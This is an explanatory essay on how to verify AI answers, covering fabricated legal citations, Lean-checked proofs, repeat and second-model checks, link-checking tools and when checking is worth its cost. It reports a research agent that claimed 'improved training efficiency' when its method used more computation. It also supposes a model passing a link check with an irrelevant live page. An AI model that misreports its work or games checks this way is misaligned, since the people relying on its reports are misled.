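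Courts often punish lawyers for how they respond after someone finds the error. In February 2026, a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*, and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In June, another appeals court fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. That court also suggested that admitting the use of AI earlier might have helped them.

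AI models can fabricate more than case names. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, the state's highest court fined a lawyer over police testimony that ChatGPT had invented. Lawyers need to check the output of specialist tools too. In a case from April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI assistant from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw. The court warned that the risk remains even with products from trusted companies.

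Charlotin's database lists the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers. He includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-fabricated material, with a few exceptions that he calls judgment calls. The attribution to AI therefore often rests on a judge's inference, which is reasonable when a lawyer cites six detailed opinions that nobody can find.

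The database also can't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many lawyers use AI and check its citations, or how many fakes the courts have missed. Some of the database's growth may come from judges and opponents learning to look for fakes. Courts have also begun to make the duty to check explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new court rule that requires filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

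## Which checks verify an answer, and what each leaves open

A court rule that makes lawyers verify their citations doesn't require them to find out how a model wrote the brief. Some people would say that nobody can verify what comes out of a black box. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can see how a language model produced a particular answer.
2. Someone who can't see how a system produced an answer can't tell whether its method is reliable.
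3. Someone who can't tell whether the method is reliable can't tell whether the answer is right.
4. So nobody can tell whether a model's answer is right.

The opening claim is mostly true, although researchers can trace parts of the computation for some short prompts. But not knowing how an answer was produced doesn't make it impossible to check. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives an example in which someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But if someone supplies a list of 300 names, a computer can check it by looking up 300 × 299 ÷ 2, or 44,850, pairs. The check is the same whether the list came from an algorithm, a lucky guess or a language model.

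### A proof that software can check

In November 2026, AI models proved a conjecture in theoretical computer science called VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There is a shortcut for calculating the determinant of larger tables. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is no such shortcut for the permanent, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of n, the number of rows.

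Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, recounts that Anthropic released a proof on 23 November and OpenAI released its own later the same day. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least about 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c. No fixed power n^k is enough, because n^k equals 2^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n however large k is.

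*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude found the proof and wrote both a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean. No human mathematician had checked the proof when Anthropic posted it, but Lean could. In Lean, the theorem and its proof are written as code, and a program called the kernel accepts the proof only if it derives the theorem from definitions, earlier theorems and axioms. The kernel applies the same test whether a person or a model wrote the code. Nobody can explain why Claude's parameters produced those 73,000 lines, but the proof's validity doesn't depend on such an explanation.

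The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone meant to prove. People have to check that themselves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, shows how easily a statement written in Lean can differ from the intended one. Fermat's last theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. A natural way to write it in Lean also allows zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

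Lean code can check a different statement from the main theorem of the paper it accompanies, much as a real source can fail to support the claim beside it. OpenAI published a large collection of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a 1960 conjecture, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean had checked the main theorem.

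Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. One recent theorem classifies the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions.

The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones. For both, it recommends that someone trustworthy write the statement in a separate file. Software then uses several kernels, written by different programmers, to check that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. A mistake in one kernel, such as the one developers found in Lean in 2026, would then matter only if the others shared it.

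The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked this way. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two independently written kernels accepted the whole proof, and that one of them went through 175,187 files in under half an hour. He ran the checks with Claude Code, an AI agent, but nobody has to trust the agent's opinion of the proof, because anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the kernels.

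Even after a proof has been checked, people may not understand why the theorem is true. In a dialogue on Computational Complexity, one of the blog's two writers admits that he can't get excited about reading the new AI proofs and that people mostly read proofs to learn techniques. So there may be good reasons to look inside a proof or a model even after verification.

Few questions can be settled by a check as strict as Lean. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that developers had released the code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result for only 38%. Where no outside check exists, developers often let a model judge the output. When GPT-4 judged the output of one chemistry system, it couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

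### Trusting a track record

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's *Grounds for Trust* (2018), a paper about computer simulations, rejects another assumption behind the argument against verification, that someone has to see a method to know it is reliable. On their view, called computational reliabilism, people can be justified in believing a simulation's results if the process gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow every step. Evidence of reliability can come from tests against known results, checks on whether small changes upset the outcome, the method's past successes and failures, and experts' knowledge.

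In 1998, Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set out a difficulty with reliabilism in general. The process that produces any single result belongs to many types, and these can have different track records. Suppose a model is right about 98% of capital cities, but only 30% of those that have changed since its training. If it names the capital of a country that has just moved its government, the 30% figure is clearly more relevant, but a user who doesn't know about the move has no reason to choose it over the 98% figure.

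Someone has to check many of a model's answers by other means to establish a track record, such as being right 98% of the time. Reliabilism therefore explains how checking some answers can justify trust in many similar ones, but it doesn't remove the need for checks.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations from AI systems rarely help people make better decisions because an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the system's advice. For example, a line drawn through a maze is a good explanation because anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

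By this standard, a citation that gives the page and the sentence is much better than a link to a 200-page report, even if the model used both sources in the same way. Fok and Weld's view seems right for someone deciding whether to accept an answer. It fits less well for a developer repairing a faulty assistant or a customer disputing a refused loan, because they need to know what caused the answer.

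### Looking up the source and reading it

The quickest check on a book, paper or court case is to look it up somewhere outside the conversation, such as a library catalogue or a court's own database. This shows whether the source exists. Asking the model for a copy doesn't, because the model can invent the text too, as ChatGPT did with the court opinions in *Mata v. Avianca*.

A search result can also mislead, because when several published papers repeat an invented reference, its title may turn up only in their bibliographies. It is safer to look for the work itself and compare its authors and year with the citation, since a model can attach the wrong names to a real title. Software can do some of this. Rao and colleagues mention one tool, CiteAudit, that was 97% accurate on artificial test cases but only 90% on real-world references.

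Opening the page and finding the relevant passage shows whether the source supports the claim. This is probably the most valuable check a user can make, given how many live links in the audits failed to support their claims. Searching the page for a number or name from the answer usually finds the passage, but the sentences around it are worth reading too, because they often contain limits that the model left out. The source could have rounded a number or written it in words, so if the search finds nothing, the reader may have to go through the whole page.

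The passage may still be wrong or out of date, so for important claims it's worth searching for sources that disagree. Searching for the claim's own wording is a poor way to find them. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee et al., 2026) explains that searching by similarity of meaning for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" returns papers that mention both X and Y, whether they confirm the effect, refute it or study something else. A reader may mistake ten results on the right topic for ten confirmations.

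Searching for the question is a better check than searching for the model's answer. Someone who searched for "PayPal CEO Alex Chriss" could easily find old pages that match GPT-5.6 Luna's outdated answer, while a search for "Who is the head of PayPal now?" would be more likely to find his successor. Even a careful search gives only partial evidence for a claim, because all the pages may contain the same copied mistake.

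### Asking the same model again

Some users check an answer by asking the question again. They have to do this in a new conversation, so that the model can't repeat its first answer from the context. A model that spreads its probability over many possibilities will then tend to give a different answer.

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2024), Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues looked for invented references by asking a model several times who wrote a work it had cited. The model often gave the right authors each time for real works, but the names often changed for invented ones. In *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), Manakul, Liusie and Gales compared each sentence that GPT-3 wrote about a person with other passages it wrote from the same prompt. They found that the other passages were less likely to support false sentences than true ones.

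Suppose that 70% of a model's references are real, and that it names the same authors each time it is asked for 90% of the real references and 20% of the invented ones. Out of 1,000 references, 630 real ones and 60 invented ones would pass this check. A reference that passes then has a 91% chance of being real, up from 70%. This helps, but searching a library catalogue would take about as long and would catch nearly all of the 60 invented references.

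Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how concentrated its probability is on one answer, but that answer can still be wrong. A model that learned a common misconception will repeat it every time. With search turned on, a model may find the same outdated page each time. The check also rejects some correct answers, as it did in Kalai and colleagues' test.

### Asking a different model

A second model helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two models were each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1%, and they would give the same wrong answer even less often. But models learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time,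 compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Disagreement between two models is a good reason to look further, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A second opinion is worth even less if the second model sees only what the first one found. Rasheed and colleagues describe research agents in which one model writes a report and another reviews it using the same evidence. The reviewer can check that the report is consistent, but can't easily detect a mistake in how the first model gathered the evidence or understood the task.

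In one reported case, an agent was supposed to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its method improved accuracy but required more computation, yet the agent still claimed "improved training efficiency" in its paper. A reviewer that checked only whether the paper matched its own accuracy figures would have approved it. For the same reason, a second model is a better check when the user gives it the original question and lets it search for itself, without showing it the first answer.

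A second model can also help with the narrower job of comparing a claim with a passage. Rao and colleagues mention a tool, SemanticCite, that classifies with 84% accuracy how well a source supports a claim. This can help a reader decide which citations to open first, though at that rate it would misjudge about 16 of every 100.

### Supplying the document and requiring exact quotations

A user who already has the relevant document can put it in the model's context and ask for a word-for-word quotation with every claim. The user then knows the source exists, and a text search will find the quotation or show that the model altered it. Features like Claude's citations make that search unnecessary, because software copies the passage.

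DeepMind's GopherCite, an early model of this kind, searched the web and gave a quotation with each answer. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) reports that people judged its answers plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for longer explanations. These figures rose to 90% and 80% when the model declined to answer the third of questions it was least confident about. The model is old, but the results show that a real quotation doesn't guarantee a well-supported answer.

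An exact quotation can mislead by leaving out the words around it. For example, "the new limit reduced injuries" is an exact quotation from a report that says "We found no evidence that the new limit reduced injuries". Reading the full sentence catches this error, but sometimes the qualification is several pages away.

Some claims can't be checked against a quotation. If a model says that a contract doesn't mention early termination, no sentence in the contract can prove it, so the user has to search for likely terms or read the whole contract. Quotations also can't verify a conclusion that draws on a whole report, because a few favorable ones don't show what the rest of the report contains.

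### Letting the model repair its own links

Rao and colleagues tested how well models could correct their own citations when given a tool for checking links. The tool is a short program that sorts web addresses much as the researchers had, into live, dead (meaning stale) and likely hallucinated. It labels anything else, such as a timeout or a blocked request, as unknown.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same 435 expert questions. Claude and GPT-5.1 could search and check links as they wrote, while Gemini wrote its answer first and checked the links afterward. All three could replace a link that failed and check again.

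| Model | Non-resolving before | Non-resolving after | Unknown after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that a simple tool reduced non-resolving links to below 1%. This is a large improvement, but the remaining rate is probably somewhat higher. Their detailed breakdown lists 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links as dead and another 1.8% as likely hallucinated, or 2.4% in total. The breakdown covers every link a model proposed, so it may include some that the model later dropped.

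The researchers opened 600 of the unknown addresses in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. If that share held for each model, it would add about two percentage points for Claude and GPT-5.1 and one for Gemini.

The tool helps only if the model acts on the results. In an early trial, the much smaller GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses that had already failed, and 48 hallucinated addresses remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were still not live.

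A working link shows only that the source exists. A model could pass the tool's check by replacing a dead link to a medical study with a live link to the journal's home page, which supports nothing in the answer. The experiment didn't measure whether the replacement pages supported the claims. This is worth measuring because a reader is likely to notice a dead link but may trust an irrelevant page that loads.

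### One claim from start to verdict

Suppose a town councillor asks an assistant whether lower speed limits make streets safer. It answers, "Lowering the limit to 30 km/h cut road injuries in Eastmere by 40%, according to the town's 2022 review." The town and its figures are invented.

The councillor clicks the link, which works, and finds the same review listed on Eastmere's website, so the source exists. She then searches the document for "40" and finds that injuries fell by 40%, from 50 to 30, in the first year on the 14 streets where the limit changed. The number is right, but the answer applied it to the whole town. The review also doesn't claim that the new limit caused the fall. Councils often choose streets that have just had a bad year, and injuries on those streets would tend to fall the next year anyway.

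Next she searches for "Eastmere speed limit results" without the number, and finds a 2025 review. Over three years, the 14 streets averaged 39 injuries a year, down 22% from 50. Injuries fell by 10% on similar streets that kept the old limit, so the 14 streets might have had about 45 a year without the change. The actual average of 39 is 13% below that.

She concludes that the citation is real but the sentence overstates it. The best estimate she can find is a reduction of about 13% on the streets with the new limit. She doesn't need to know whether the model took the 40% from the review or from memory, because she now has a better figure and its source. Asking the assistant again would have been quicker, but it might well have found the same 2022 review and repeated the 40%.

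The table summarizes what each check can establish. A "hint" is evidence that should change how closely someone looks, without settling the matter.

| Check | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? | Did the model use it? | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look it up outside the conversation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Run a link checker | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Open it and read the passage | Yes | Yes | No | No |
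| Search for contrary sources | No | No | No | Partly |
| Ask the same model again, once or many times | Hint | No | No | Hint |
| Ask a different model | Hint | Hint | No | Hint |
| Supply the document and require quotations | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Change the document and ask again | No | No | Partly | No |

Checking a proof in Lean, redoing a sum, or running code to see whether it works tests the result directly. These checks aren't in the table because they need no source.

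### When checking costs as much as the work

The councillor might spend twenty minutes on one sentence. Rasheed and colleagues argue that most of the work of checking a research agent's report is tracing which passage supports which sentence, and they propose measuring this effort as part of a system's quality. A reader who spent four minutes on each of the 113 addresses in an average report from Google's agent would need about seven and a half hours, and could have done much of the research themselves in that time.

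Even software checks can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at the company's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He needed temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A rough rule is that a check is worth making if:

chance the claim is wrong × chance the check would reveal it × cost of acting on the error > cost of the check

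Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check would catch nine errors in ten, and acting on a false claim would cost $2,000. The check is worth up to 0.1 × 0.9 × $2,000, or $180, which easily covers twenty minutes of most people's time. If the error would cost only $20, the check is worth up to $1.80. People can't know these numbers exactly, but this calculation shows why the same sentence may be worth checking in a court filing and not in dinner conversation.

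The first claims to check are usually those that would change the decision if they were false. Among those, exact figures, recent events, obscure facts and strong conclusions are more likely to be wrong than widely documented facts. Claims without a source are also worth checking, although they are easy to skip because there is no link to open.

For the rest, a reader can check a random sample. If a fifth of a long report's citations fail, ten random checks will find at least one failure 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). If only one in twenty fails, that drops to about 40%. A small sample is therefore a decent way to reject a bad report, but a clean result doesn't show that any particular claim is sound. The sample has to be random because people who pick citations that look easy to check will probably choose the better ones.

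None of these methods works well for finding omissions, because they all start from something the answer contains. For example, checking what the travel assistant wrote about its partner hotels would never turn up a cheaper hotel next door. For a question like that, it may be better to spend ten minutes making a short list from an ordinary search first, and then ask the assistant what is missing from it.
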